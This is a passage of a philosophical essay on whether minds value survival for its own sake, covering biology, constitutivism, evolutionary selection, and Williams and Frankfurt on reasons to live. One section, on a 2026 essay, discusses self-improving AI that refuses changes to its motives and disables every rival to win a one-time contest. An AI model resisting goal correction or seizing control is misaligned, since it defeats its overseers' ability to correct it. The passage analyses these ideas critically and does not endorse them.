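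Weber and Varela apply the exact definition of autopoiesis to single cells, and they say that an animal with many cells gets its autonomy largely from how its nervous system is organised. While the soldier is in mid-air, his cells are still repairing their membranes, so at that level he is still maintaining himself. But what he wants depends on his nervous system, and we can't infer it from the chemistry of his cells.

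### Minds without a metabolism

The archivist does not produce its own parts. Its operators replace the disks and pay for the electricity. Jonas distinguished an organism, which has an identity of its own, from an artefact, whose identity is given to it by people. Barandiaran and colleagues note that people usually call a robot an agent only because its parts are mechanically held together and it does what its designer considers useful. On this view, the library matters to the operators, and the archivist is a tool they use to look after it.

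The theory doesn't rule out artificial minds altogether. Barandiaran and colleagues say that agency is not restricted to living organisms, provided the system's organisation sustains itself in the right way. An archivist that earned money, bought its own power and rebuilt its own hardware might qualify. Even so, Barandiaran's *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025) starts from self-maintaining protocells, very simple precursors of living cells, and works up to human autonomy.

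This has an odd result, though. Imagine two archivists that run the same code, make the same forecasts about the library and respond to a fire in the same way, except that one pays its own electricity bill. If only the one that pays has a goal, then having a goal depends on who is responsible for maintenance. Barandiaran and colleagues would probably answer that paying a bill is too superficial, and that the whole organisation of the system has to depend on its own activity. But it is still hard to see why that should determine what the system is trying to achieve.

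Functionalists have a simpler view. They hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, defined by its causes, its interactions with other states, and the behaviour it leads to. The archivist has a state that makes it prefer actions it expects to protect the library, leads it to repair the roof when the roof leaks, and combines with new information to produce new plans. According to functionalists, being in that state is wanting the library to stay intact. A programmer gave the archivist this goal, but our goals came from somewhere too, and we don't usually say that a person's love of music belongs to the parents who encouraged it.

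Functionalists can support this point with a well-known kind of thought experiment, in which surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with battery-powered devices that have exactly the same effects on their neighbours, and eventually do the same for the rest of her body. She would go on planning her daughter's wedding throughout. Jonas's followers would have to say that at some stage she stopped wanting the wedding to go well, although nothing in her reasoning or behaviour changed.

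They might accept this and say that nothing would *matter* to the woman any longer. This is a serious reply if it means she would no longer feel anything, since functionalism about feelings is much more controversial than functionalism about goals. But then feeling is what counts, as it was with Rand's indestructible robot, and nobody has shown that metabolism produces feeling. A bacterium has a metabolism and may well feel nothing. The functionalist still seems to have the better answer to the more modest question of whether a mind without a metabolism can have goals.

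### Acting as self-constitution

Korsgaard's view belongs to a family of theories called constitutivism. Ferrero's *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (2009) says that constitutivists hope to derive the requirements of reason and morality from what it takes to be an agent. On their view, anyone who systematically ignored those requirements would no longer be an agent, just as someone who ignored the rules of chess would not be playing chess. Since in some sense we can't help being agents, the requirements bind us regardless of what we want.

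For Korsgaard, agency is the capacity for self-constitution. A person typically has many impulses at once. If one of them simply causes him to move, as when a man reaches for a cigarette without thinking, he has hardly acted. To act, he has to step back, ask whether the impulse gives him a reason, and decide according to a principle. The principle makes the decision belong to him as a whole rather than to one of his impulses. Korsgaard thinks that the principles that can do this are Kant's: one must take the means to one's ends, and one must act only on principles that one could will as a universal law. A person makes himself into a single agent by following them, and he has to keep doing so because new impulses keep arriving.

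Korsgaard's account of agency sounds like Jonas's account of metabolism, and she does compare agents to organisms, which also make themselves into what they are. But her agent maintains a unity of will. A man in a coma has a living body but little or no unity of will, while a dying woman who calmly arranges her affairs may have an exceptionally unified will. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard says that people who betray the identity they most value may be as good as dead, or worse. A person may therefore have to choose between preserving the self she constitutes and preserving the body that keeps it alive.

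The soldier may be in that position. Suppose he has always thought of himself as someone who would protect the others. If he covers the grenade, he dies acting as a whole person on a principle he accepts, whereas if he freezes, his body survives but fear determines what he does. Korsgaard's theory handles his case better than the biological one because it doesn't require him to stay alive.

The archivist fits less well. It has a single goal and ranks every option by it, so it is perfectly unified when it deletes itself to make room for the better guardian. But it doesn't have to work for this unity, because it has no competing impulses to put in order. Nor does it step back and ask whether the library is worth protecting. Korsgaard might deny for this reason that it is an agent in the full sense. If so, it lacks reflection, which a wish to live would not give it.

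### Why be an agent?

The best-known objection to theories like Korsgaard's comes from the philosopher David Enoch. He imagines a "shmagent", a being much like an agent but without the aim that is supposed to make something an agent. Korsgaard tells it that nobody can act without aiming at self-constitution. The shmagent replies, in a speech by Enoch that Ferrero quotes, "But why should I be an agent?" It is happy to perform "shmactions", which are like actions but lack the aim.

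This is a problem because agency may be like chess. The rules of chess bind a player only if she has a reason to play, and they don't supply that reason. If agency is similar, its standards bind us only if we have a reason to be agents, and that reason has to come from outside agency. Constitutivists could try to derive their standards from a wider activity that includes both agents and shmagents, which Ferrero calls "uberagency". But Ferrero notes that Enoch could then imagine a being indifferent to uberagency, and so on for ever.

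Ferrero answers that agency differs from chess in two ways. Every other activity falls under it, since anyone who plays chess or joins a club is already acting as an agent. We also can't step outside it to ask whether it is worthwhile. A chess player can leave the board and consider whether to go on playing, but someone who considers whether to go on being an agent is weighing reasons, which is what agents do. A shmagent could therefore ask for a reason only by really taking part in the argument, which would already make it an agent.

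This resembles Rothbard's claim about arguing against life and has some of the same limits. Even if the shmagent is badly placed to ask the question, the question may still lack a good answer. Some defenders of constitutivism prefer not to rely on this point. In *The Shmagency Question* (2015), Matthew Silverstein argues that both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's norms comes from, and so have overestimated the force of Enoch's objection. In *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, Hille Paakkunainen argues that the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons to act even if nobody had a reason to be an agent.

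Paakkunainen's suggestion seems promising, because a person can have good reasons as a parent without first having had a good reason to become one. But this dispute hardly affects the question of survival, because Ferrero's defence allows an agent to give up agency deliberately. People fall asleep on purpose, and some take their own lives. Ferrero says that someone considering suicide is not a shmagent, because asking whether there is good enough reason to go on is a way of complying with the standards of agency. If she decides to die, she still has to maintain herself as an agent until she has carried out the decision. Whether her reasons are good is a separate question, which depends on her circumstances and on what else is valuable.

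### Lasting long enough to act

Ferrero's remark separates an agent's need to maintain itself while it acts from the goal of survival, which is easily confused with it. If an action lasts from t₀ to t₁, the agent must exist and hold its purposes steady throughout that time. An agent that has its own survival as a terminal goal also wants to exist after t₁, whether or not it has anything left to do.

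The archivist's self-deletion shows that a mind can need to keep itself running to finish a task without wanting to continue for its own sake. Suppose the archivist takes four seconds to check that its successor is working and then send the deletion command. If it crashed after two seconds, the deletion would fail, so it has to keep itself running for all four, but only to complete the deletion. Similarly, the soldier must keep control of himself, against his instincts, for the second or so before he reaches the grenade.

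A defender of the constitutive claim might reply that agents nearly always have some further action in view, so the short periods during which they must keep going join up to cover a whole life. This is often true of people. But the periods join up only because the agent wants to do further things, so the reason to continue is instrumental, of the kind Omohundro and Bostrom described. When someone has finished the last thing she cared about, the requirement to hold together while acting gives her no reason to begin another action.

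A person can also have survival as his only goal and still barely manage to act. Another man in the same trench, wanting only to live, might start for the dugout, turn back for his rifle, drop it, run towards the wire and then run back, reacting to each new fright.

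## Natural selection and the wish to survive

A soldier in a trench who wants only to live fears shells for much the same reason that a rabbit fears foxes. Both descend from animals that avoided danger long enough to breed. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, imagines a creature that treats a threat to its life as a reason to approach. It would run off cliffs and seek out its predators, and its kind would soon die out.

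Natural selection explains why nearly every animal flees, hides or fights when something threatens to kill it. A commenter in *What is human morals and metamorals?*, the discussion below Yudkowsky's essay "Value is Fragile", went further and argued that evolution can't work on anything indestructible, so all naturally evolved beings must be fragile and must have come to value protecting themselves. If that were right, survival would be a universal goal, at least among evolved minds.

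But selection favours survival only as far as it helps genes spread. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky points out that steel skin is no use to an organism if it comes with 1 per cent less reproductive capacity.

### Many drives

Selection didn't give animals the goal of spreading their genes either. Yudkowsky's explanation is that brains able to plan evolved late. For millions of years before that, animals learned from rewards, and selection favored rewards for things that were close at hand and usually led to offspring. An animal can like the taste of fat without working out that eating it in autumn will help it breed in spring. When our ancestors began to plan, they planned how to get the rewards they already had. People today want food, sex, status and the company of their children, and they have invented sweets and condoms, which let them enjoy eating and sex without helping to spread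 their genes.

Animals seem to avoid death in the same way. Pain, hunger, fear of heights and the panic of suffocation each protect an animal from a different danger, and each can fail separately. The urge to breathe, for example, comes mainly from a build-up of carbon dioxide, not from a lack of oxygen. Swimmers who breathe too fast before a long dive lower their carbon dioxide and sometimes black out underwater without feeling any need to surface. A gazelle may want to escape a lion and want to drink without having a further goal of staying alive.

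Yudkowsky also describes what a mind that cared only about spreading its genes would do. A woman with such a mind who was past childbearing would look after her grandchildren until illness made her take more from the family than she gave, and would then kill herself. She would avoid death for most of her life, but only as a means to spreading her genes. So a mind could avoid death because of a collection of separate fears, or because it cared only about reproduction, without having survival as a terminal goal.

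### When dying leaves more descendants

Some animals breed once and die. A sockeye salmon usually spends two or three years at sea, then stops eating and swims upriver, in some populations for more than 1,000 kilometres. The female lays a few thousand eggs in the gravel, and both parents die within weeks. Nearly all male antechinuses, mouse-sized marsupials of Australia, die at about a year old, after a mating season of a few weeks. They can mate for many hours at a time, and their stress hormones rise so high that their immune systems collapse. Many of the females survive to raise the young.

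A rough calculation shows how selection can favour this. Let *a* be the chance that a female salmon survives to breed again, and *j* the chance that an egg grows into a breeding adult. Each egg carries half of her genes, so her survival does as much for the spread of her genes as this number of extra eggs:

a / (0.5 × j)

If *a* is 0.05 and *j* is 0.001, her survival is worth 100 eggs. If she can turn the reserves that would have kept her alive into 500 more eggs, genes that lead her to do so will spread. If *a* were 0.5, her survival would be worth 1,000 eggs, and she would do better to keep some of those reserves. Atlantic salmon sometimes live to spawn again.

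An animal can also spread its genes by helping its relatives. The biologist William Hamilton summed this up in a rule. Selection favours a sacrifice when

r × B > C

where C is the cost to the animal's own reproduction, B is the gain to a relative's, and r measures how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is 0.5. An animal that dies to save three siblings, all with the same prospects as itself, gains 1.5 for a cost of 1. If it saved only one, it would gain 0.5, and genes for the sacrifice would not spread.

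A honeybee worker dies when she stings a mammal, because her barbed sting catches in the skin and tears out of her body. The sting goes on pumping venom and gives off a scent that brings other workers to the attack. She loses less by dying than it seems, since she seldom lays eggs of her own and in summer lives for only about six weeks. The colony loses a few weeks' work by one of tens of thousands of workers, while a successful raid on the hive could destroy the queen's brood, which shares many of her genes.

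Colonies of the Brazilian ant *Forelius pusillus* close their nests with sand every evening, and one to eight workers stay outside to finish hiding the entrance. These workers can't get back in, and most do not survive the night, even with no enemy in sight.

Nobody knows whether social insects want anything, but Street suggests that if we had evolved more like them, we might see our own survival as good only when it was useful to the community. We would then be evolved minds with the same attitude to ourselves as the archivist. Selection explains why nearly all animals avoid most causes of death, and why people have what the philosopher Thomas Metzinger calls an existence bias. But the claim that evolved beings must value protecting themselves is too strong, because a mind could evolve without a terminal wish to live.

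### Selection among value systems

Another argument from selection is about competition between value systems, and it doesn't depend on what any animal wants. Value systems that lead their holders to neglect survival disappear along with those holders, so eventually only value systems that promote survival will remain. On this argument, survival is special whatever anyone values.

The philosopher Stephen Pepper defended a moderate version in *Survival Value* (1969). He argued that human values come from purposes, which aim at satisfaction, and from natural selection, which now works mostly on cultures and favours those that adapt. The two often conflict, and in an emergency a society may have to give up a great deal of satisfaction to survive. Pepper was thinking of nuclear war. He thought selection was more than a condition for having values, because it creates some values and blocks others.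 But he called the view that survival is the supreme end a caricature.

Pepper was surely right that selection affects which values people hold. It is less clear that selection sets a standard of its own. Thirst makes some of a man's actions correct and others mistaken because he is trying to get something to drink. Pepper mentions critics who compared selection to snow that settles on the mountain tops and melts in the valleys. He answers that selection acts on living things, which can adapt. That is a real difference, but it doesn't show that anyone is trying to bring about the result of selection.

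The argument also confuses the survival of a value system with the survival of its holders. Suppose that each decade 95 per cent of the people who hold system A survive and remain faithful to it, but only 80 per cent of those who hold system B do, because B asks them to take risks for strangers. If neither makes converts, then after a century A will keep 60 per cent of its holders and B 11 per cent. But if the courage of B's holders attracts one convert for every four who remain, B stays the same size, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, while A continues to shrink. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have almost died out. The Catholic priesthood in the West has required celibacy for much longer, and has lasted by recruiting the sons of lay families. Selection here favours a system that keeps and replaces its holders, and they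 need not have any strong wish to live.

### Self-perpetuation as the only drive

The claim that survival comes before every other goal looks stronger if it covers everything that lasts. Freestone, in *There is only one goal or drive*, illustrates this with a bacterium that lives inside the Hawaiian bobtail squid. The bacteria's glow hides the squid's silhouette against the night sky, and the squid feeds them sugar. Each bacterium releases a signalling molecule and glows only when the molecule is concentrated, as it is when many bacteria crowd together inside the squid but not in open water. The bacteria glow because glowing helped them persist, so Freestone says it would be odd to treat survival as a by-product of glowing. He thinks all other apparent goals also exist because they helped something persist.

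He reverses Omohundro and Bostrom's account by making self-perpetuation the final goal and all other goals means to it. He argues that something can perpetuate itself without having any other goal, but can't pursue another goal for long without perpetuating itself.

Freestone's argument, like Rand's, supports only the enabling sense. He admits that his central claim, that whatever fails to perpetuate itself tends to fade away, is tautological, and he thinks that goals are, strictly speaking, illusions. So he is explaining why certain behaviour exists rather than what anyone wants. He also grants that in the long run it is genes that persist.

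A reader objected that many people want sex but not children, so minds can be sidetracked from self-reproduction. Freestone replied that if enough people lived that way, humans would start to disappear. That is probably true, but a prediction about population size doesn't show that couples who use contraception secretly want children.

### Universal instrumental values

A commenter on "Value is Fragile" argued that if competition rewards some values, perhaps we should adopt them before our competitors do. The commenter's example was Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, which judged positions with a formula of about 8,000 parts. Someone who lost the whole formula could rebuild it, or build something better, knowing only that the aim was to win. The commenter thought human values were similar "implementation details", and that clinging to them would cripple us.

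A critic answered that this depends on what Deep Blue cares about. If it had feelings and enjoyed each of the 8,000 parts whether or not it won, those parts would be its real goal, and its programmers' wish to win at chess would not matter to it. We are in the same position with respect to natural selection.

The first commenter recommended pursuing "universal instrumental values", such as survival and control of resources, which help with almost any long-term goal. On this view, dying out is very bad for both minds and genes. People who pursued short-term pleasure might drive humanity extinct, or leave it too weak to resist aliens who had wasted no resources on pleasure. One proposed compromise was to pursue the instrumental values until the universe was secure and then return to other values. The commenter doubted that we could ever know it was secure.

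The critic then offered a choice between extinction and a future in which humanity survives forever but a sadistic artificial intelligence constantly tortures every person who ever lives. The critic thought any sane person would choose extinction, because the reason to avoid it is that the dead can't pursue what they value, and people under constant torture couldn't either.

Most of us would probably agree, and if so, survival isn't our overriding goal, though it may still be a terminal one. But a mind that wanted only humanity's survival would choose the second future without inconsistency.

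### What survival costs

The commenter replied that the real choice would rarely be so stark, and that we might be able to give up some of our values for a better chance of surviving. The critic accepted this and said that people already make such trades. They work to stay alive and also take small risks, such as driving, for a more interesting life. By the end, the two differed mainly about how much to give up.

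In a simple model of such a bargain, extinction scores 0 and survival with all our values intact scores 1. A policy's value is the share of our values it keeps multiplied by the chance that we survive.

| Policy | Share of values kept | Chance of survival | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Give up a tenth | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| Give up a fifth | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.76 |

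Survival counts only for what we could do with it, so how much we should sacrifice for it depends on our other values. Raising the chance of survival from 0.80 to 0.95 would justify giving up a tenth of those values, but not a fifth. The limit is about 16 per cent, since 0.80 / 0.95 is about 0.84. Even certain survival would not justify giving up more than a fifth.

A terminal wish to survive would justify a larger sacrifice for better odds of survival. Suppose survival is worth an extra 0.5 in itself. Keeping everything now scores 0.80 × 1.5 = 1.2, and giving up a fifth scores 0.95 × 1.3 = 1.235, so giving up a fifth becomes worthwhile. The limit on what is worth giving up rises to about 24 per cent. If survival were overriding, there would be no limit, and we would give up every other value for the smallest improvement in our chances. We would also accept the future of endless torture.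 With only the extra 0.5, we would still reject that future, because its large negative score, say −5, would rise only to −4.5.

In the model, losing a tenth of our values reduces the future's value by a tenth. Yudkowsky argues in his essay that human value instead has several dimensions, and that losing just one could make the future worthless. If people lost the capacity for boredom, for example, they might repeat a single pleasant experience forever. On his view, giving up the wrong tenth would score 0.95 × 0 = 0, so it would be better to keep all our values and accept the risk.

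### Which goals would win

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) makes the same argument about intelligence rather than survival. It accepts that strange minds are possible and that intelligence does not bring human morality with it. But it argues that we should not expect a mind that keeps improving itself to keep a narrow goal it picked up in training, because among agents that compete and rewrite themselves, those whose goals favour greater intelligence and more options have an advantage.

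A mind that wants only paperclips, for example, has to keep its idea of a paperclip intact while its understanding of physics changes completely. It also has to refuse changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable, and hold off rivals that don't have to protect a fixed goal. The essay follows the philosopher Nick Land in concluding that the means selected by competition become ends, and that the highest of these is intelligence, because it improves all other means.

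The argument's most serious difficulty, as the essay admits, is that a mind with a narrow goal might need to win only once. It could then disable every rival and stop competing. The essay replies that controlling everything is itself very hard. The winner would have to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't foresee, so it would still need more intelligence. But it could need intelligence for these tasks and still want it only for the sake of paperclips. The argument needs evidence that keeping the old goal puts a mind at enough of a disadvantage to lose the contest, and the essay doesn't estimate that disadvantage. It does name results that would count against the argument, such as capable systems that keep their original targets while their concepts change.

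One critic objected that the orthogonality thesis never denied that some goals are more likely than others to emerge from competition. This seems right about the weak form of the thesis and mostly right about the strong form, though if keeping a narrow goal put a mind at a large enough disadvantage, that would be a kind of inefficiency. Another reader doubted that competition favours intelligence at all. Ants thrive by fitting their surroundings closely, and huge numbers of simple agents that copied themselves quickly might beat a few brilliant ones. The essay's author answered that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and that we could change their surroundings faster than they could adapt.

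The essay also argues that a mind clever enough to conquer its rivals would probably notice that its goal was an accident of training. A commenter replied that it would notice and not care, just as people know that their love for their children is a product of evolution and love them anyway.

### From what lasts to what we should value

These arguments differ on what selection favours: genes, self-perpetuating things, converts, intelligence or ants. If things were worth valuing because they last, we couldn't know what to value until we saw what lasted, and the answer would change with the environment. Even if a catastrophe spared only the minds that wanted to live, that would give a new mind no reason to want the same.

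One commenter on the 2026 essay argued this point using the example of "locusts", agents that only spread and consume energy. Unlimited competition might lead to a universe of locusts. Someone who thinks the outcome of selection is good would then have to call that universe good or admit to judging it by some other standard. Land's followers would presumably prefer a universe full of thought, but that would mean they value thought rather than whatever wins.

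A value also doesn't have to last to succeed. The World Health Organization's smallpox campaign had one goal, to eradicate the disease. The last natural case occurred in 1977, the organisation declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and the campaign then wound down. The people who ran it had good reason to be pleased. They also had other values that persisted, as a defender of the selection argument could point out, but it would be strange to think less of the campaign because it ended.

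Selection does give anyone who wants her values to go on affecting the world a practical reason to ask whether they can withstand competition, just as Pepper feared that a society blind to the demands of survival would perish. But that reason comes from her values. If she learned that only locusts could win, she would have no reason to become one, and might do better to try to limit the competition.

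### Street's dilemma

Most people are convinced that survival really does matter. Street asks how far we should trust such convictions, given where they came from. She argues against realists, who hold that some truths about value are independent of all our evaluative attitudes. She lists six judgements that people accept across times and cultures. The first is that if something would promote one's survival, that is a reason in favour of it. The others concern family, one's own children, gratitude, altruism and revenge. She thinks our ancestors passed on something more basic than these judgements, a tendency to feel that a situation calls for a certain response, as a chimpanzee may feel when something threatens its young.

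Realists then have two options, and Street rejects both. The first is to say that selection has nothing to do with the truth about value. In that case our value judgements are like a boat that sets out for Bermuda but goes wherever the wind and tides take it, and it would be remarkable luck if many of them were true. Street argues that reflection can't fix this, because we can only test some of our judgements against others, and selection has shaped them all.

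Or realists may say that selection led us towards the truth, because ancestors who could recognise real reasons did better. Derek Parfit suggested that we might have evolved to respond to reasons as cheetahs evolved to be fast. Street thinks a better explanation is that judging survival to matter helped our ancestors by making them act in ways that kept them alive, whether or not the judgement was true. This explanation is simpler, since it doesn't need independent truths about value. It also explains why we make these particular judgements instead of others.

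If Street is right, we would find the value of survival obvious whether or not it was real, so the fact that nearly everyone does is poor evidence that a mind without that goal is making a mistake. This doesn't show that the judgement is false, and it casts no more doubt on the value of survival than on that of kindness or gratitude, which are on the same list. But someone who holds that survival has a special normative standing can't just appeal to how certain it seems.

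David Enoch gives one realist reply in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* (2010). He says that realists must explain why our beliefs about value match the independent truths, and he offers what he calls a pre-established harmony. Two clocks can agree without affecting each other if the same person set both. Similarly, if survival is good and selection shaped our beliefs to favour whatever promotes survival, many of those beliefs will be roughly correct, even though we never detected the truth.

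This may be a fair answer to a general sceptic, since nobody can defend beliefs about value without assuming at least one. But it does not help us decide whether survival has a special standing, because it assumes that survival is good. The explanation also seems to need only the assumption that survival is usually good, which someone who regards survival as one good among many can accept.

In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Skarsaune uses pleasure rather than survival to explain how selection could have led us to true judgements about value. Selection made us enjoy food, sex, the welfare of our children and the respect of others, because those who enjoyed these things pursued them harder and left more offspring. We then came to judge these things good. If pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it, most of those judgements are true, because the pleasantness of these things makes them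 good. If pleasure is not usually good, many of our beliefs about value are false, but Skarsaune thinks realists should accept that anyway. He adds that inherited tendencies unconnected with pleasure and pain have less power over us. For instance, Christian ethics rejects repaying harm with harm, and Nietzsche rejected the admiration of altruism.

His reply only partly justifies the wish to survive. It supports the judgement that a meal or an evening with friends is good, and a person has to be alive to enjoy either. But it does not support the judgement that we have a reason to stay alive for its own sake. On this account, the only thing in favour of a life of unrelieved pain would be whatever else the person cared about.

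Street's own solution is to give up realism. On the kind of view she prefers, what a mind has reason to do depends on its own evaluative attitudes, including those it would hold after careful reflection. People who want to live would then usually have a reason to live. If a reflective mind had evolved like a honeybee and, after full consideration, still valued its life only for the good of the hive, it would have no other reason to preserve itself.

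## Whether people want to live for its own sake

Some people would say they want to live because they have things to do, and others would say they simply want to live. If having things to do is the whole explanation, survival is only a means to other goals, even for humans. If people simply want to live, survival is a terminal goal for them, though it may not outweigh their other goals.

### Desires that give a reason to go on

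In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that people need something to live for. The title comes from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, who has taken an elixir of life and has been 42 years old for 300 years. Nothing interests her any longer, so she refuses another dose and dies. Williams thought that anyone with a recognisable human character would eventually run out of reasons to continue, as she did.

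To explain those reasons, he pointed out that many desires are conditional on being alive. Gorman (2016) gives the example of wanting to go on wearing youthful clothes if one lives into one's nineties. This desire gives a person a reason to dress a certain way at 92 but no reason to reach that age. The desire to eat when hungry gives her no reason to stay alive either, since she will be hungry only if she is alive.

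Suppose a man is asking himself whether to go on living. He can't settle the question by consulting desires he has only on the assumption that he will be alive. But he may also want to finish a novel, and this desire doesn't depend on that assumption, so it gives him a reason to stay alive. Williams called such desires categorical.

A person can have a categorical desire without wanting to live for its own sake. The novelist may want only the book, which gives him a reason to live because nobody else can write it. The parent's desire for her child to live is also categorical, and it leads her to step in front of a truck. In a later essay, "Persons, Character and Morality", Williams described "ground projects", commitments so central to a person that without them it would be unclear why he should go on. He accepted that such a project might require the person to die for it.

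### Frankfurt's reversal

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, replied that Williams "has it backward". Frankfurt argued that we look for worthwhile projects because we already intend to go on living and would rather not be bored. In his view, the wish to live isn't based on reasons, although it gives us reasons for many other things. It comes from love of living, which presumably results from natural selection. He doesn't mean that we always enjoy living, since we often don't.

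He supports this with three observations. When we hear that someone acted to save his own life, we don't need to ask about his projects to see that he had a reason. Many people also put up with great suffering just to stay alive. And people so miserable that they want to die would rather end the misery and go on living, if they could.

The first observation doesn't show much. We don't ask a woman running for a bus whether she has anywhere to go, because people who run for buses nearly always do. We may likewise take it for granted that people have projects. The second is better evidence, but pain and the panic of suffocation can keep people alive whether or not they have any further wish to live. The third seems right about misery, but it doesn't cover someone who isn't miserable and has finished what she wanted to do.

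Even if Frankfurt is right, survival is one goal among others. He thinks practically all human beings want survival for its own sake, and he calls it perhaps the most commanding of our final ends. But he lists others that are just as basic, including health, contact with other people, and freedom from chronic suffering and extreme boredom. He also accepts that a person can have a better reason to do something other than save his life, and can even have convincing reasons to die.

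Frankfurt thinks a mind without the goal could have something wrong with it even if it had made no error of reasoning. Hume wrote that a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched is not being unreasonable. Frankfurt agrees that this preference involves no error of logic, but says we would rightly call the man crazy. Similarly, someone who loved death for its own sake would not have miscalculated or overlooked anything, but Frankfurt calls his will "deformed" and says the rest of us would be unable to make sense of him.

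This criticism applies to fewer people than it may seem to. The soldier who covers the grenade doesn't love death, and Frankfurt says it is not terribly hard to understand a person who chooses death for the sake of something else. Frankfurt also denies that anything is important independently of us, so his standard comes from what human beings can't help caring about. People might find the archivist program baffling because it is indifferent to its own existence, but he gives no reason to think that a mind with a different nature must meet that standard.

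### A person with nothing left to do

Suppose a lexicographer has published the dictionary she spent forty years on. Her friends have died, nobody depends on her, and she wants nothing in particular from the future, though she is comfortable and in good spirits. Her doctor finds an infection that will kill her painlessly in her sleep unless she takes a course of tablets.

If Williams is right, she has no reason to take the tablets. She wants a good breakfast tomorrow only if she is alive to eat it. She need not want to die either, and may not care whether she lives or dies. If Frankfurt is right, she will take the tablets without asking why, and then look for something to do. Because the infection is painless, it doesn't trigger the fears that make people's behaviour hard to interpret.

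Real cases are rarely so clear. Most people who finish a long project find another, as Frankfurt would expect. Williams could say that they had other categorical desires all along, such as curiosity about how a grandchild will turn out. But the lexicographer might take the tablets because she wants to see another spring. If Williams counts this as a categorical desire, merely wanting to go on perceiving the world gives her a reason to live, and his view is hard to tell apart from Frankfurt's.

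Scripter (2024), in *Ground Projects and the Joy of Living*, uses the philosopher Masahiro Morioka's idea of the joy of life to argue that projects may organise a life but aren't its only source of meaning. On this view, the lexicographer might take the tablets because she enjoys her mornings. She would then have something to live for that isn't a project, but she may want to live only for the sake of the enjoyment.

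Frankfurt says that Williams's account fits only people who are seriously depressed. If he inferred their depression only from their lack of interest in living, no one could be a counterexample to his view, which is the same problem Spinoza's hidden causes had. But doctors can look for depression in other ways, such as asking about sleep, appetite and concentration, so his claim is testable.

Dutch researchers have studied older people who wish to die although they are not severely ill. Hartog and colleagues (2020) surveyed about 21,000 people aged 55 and over and found that just over 1 per cent had such a wish persistently. Van Wijngaarden and colleagues (2015) interviewed 25 older people who felt that their lives were complete and no longer worth living. The interviewees talked about loneliness, tiredness, fear of becoming dependent, and the pain of no longer mattering.

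Frankfurt could say that these people hate being lonely and tired, and don't hate life. No longer mattering is closer to what Williams had in mind. Still, far more than 1 per cent of people over 55 must have finished the main work of their lives, and nearly all of them apparently want to go on living. This slightly favours Frankfurt, although most of them probably still have smaller attachments that Williams could point to. Williams himself remarked that it is best never to ask whether life is desirable. Frankfurt may be right about people who never ask, while Williams may be right about what can persuade someone who does.

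### Whether being alive is good in itself

Even if everyone loves living, a person who didn't would be overlooking something only if living is good. Nagel (1970), in *Death*, holds that it is. Some things in a person's experience make her life better and others make it worse, and he thinks that what remains when we set all of these aside is "emphatically positive". A life can therefore be worth living even if the bad in it outweighs the good:

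value of a life = value of its contents + value of being alive

If a life's contents are worth −5 and being alive is worth 8, the life is worth 3. If the contents are worth −12, the life is worth −4, so on Nagel's view the value of survival can be outweighed. Nagel doesn't value the mere functioning of the body. He thinks almost everyone would be indifferent between dying now and falling now into a coma that ends in death twenty years later.

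Lee, in *The Neutrality of Life*, argues that being alive adds no value of its own to a life. If each year alive added the same amount, an endless life of neutral grey experience, with no pleasure, desire, knowledge or friendship, would be better than any excellent life of normal length. If every life instead got the same fixed bonus, the bonus would have to be large enough to make up for 73 years of a moderately bad life, so it could also make up for a single minute of horror. Lee calculates that this minute could be about 38 million times as bad as an average minute of those 73 years, and a life that consisted only of that minute would still count as worth living.

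A defender of Nagel might suggest that the value builds up quickly at first and then levels off. Suppose that being alive for t years is worth

100 × t / (t + 20)

Eighty years of being alive then adds 80. If the contents of those years are worth −0.9 a year, or −72 in all, the life totals 8 and is still worth living. An endless grey life is never worth more than 100, while an excellent life at 10 a year for eighty years is worth 880. But a mildly good life at 0.2 a year for eighty years is worth only 16 + 80 = 96, slightly less than 500 years of grey experience. A minute-long life could also be worth living even if its contents were about five times as bad per year as those of the bad eighty-year life. So both of Lee's objections still apply, as he says they will for every version of the view, but these numbers make their implications much easier to accept.

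Nagel might also object that the grey life leaves out too much. He lists perception, desire, activity and thought as goods of human life, and Lee's example removes desire and nearly everything one could perceive or do. The reply is reasonable, but it means that what he values is a collection of very general activities found in nearly every conscious life. If we removed them one by one, it isn't clear that he would think anything good was left.

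Nagel and Williams disagree about how much life it would be good to have. Nagel thinks that a person's future seems open-ended to her, so death takes away possible goods at any age. Noonan (2013), in *The Life-Value of Death*, answers that people depend on nature and on one another, and that a person who understands this can see her own death as good even while she still enjoys living. His first example is willing self-sacrifice. That example seems to show that other people can matter more to someone than her own life, but it doesn't show that she has had as much life as would be good for her.

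Raz (2001), in *The value of staying alive*, denies that life is good in itself. He calls it a precondition of good things, and normally a conditional good, meaning that staying alive is valuable to a person if the activities, relationships and experiences still to come are valuable. This supports only the enabling sense of privilege. It doesn't make killing acceptable in Raz's view, because he argues in *Respecting people* (2009) that the duty to respect other people's lives can't rest on how valuable continued life is to them.

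In a 2012 lecture, Raz considered two people in great and constant pain, one of whom chooses to die and the other to live. He saw no mistake in either choice. Edward (2022), in *Euthanasia and well-being*, reads him as saying that the choice to live is what makes such a life worth living. Edward points out that this seems inconsistent with Raz's earlier view that people pursue goals because they think the goals have value that doesn't depend on being chosen. Raz could perhaps avoid the difficulty by saying that experiencing the world has some value even in great pain, and that reasonable people can give that value different weights. Both people could then be right, and the one who chose death would not have overlooked any good.

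An older tradition treats life as one good among several. In *Thomas Aquinas on Natural Law and Positive Law*, a selection from his *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas says that reason recognises as good whatever humans are naturally inclined towards. He begins with self-preservation, which he thinks we share with every substance. He then lists sex and raising children, which we share with other animals, and finally knowing the truth about God and living in society, which belong to us as rational beings. He puts self-preservation first because it is the most widely shared inclination, and he does not say in this passage that it outweighs the others.

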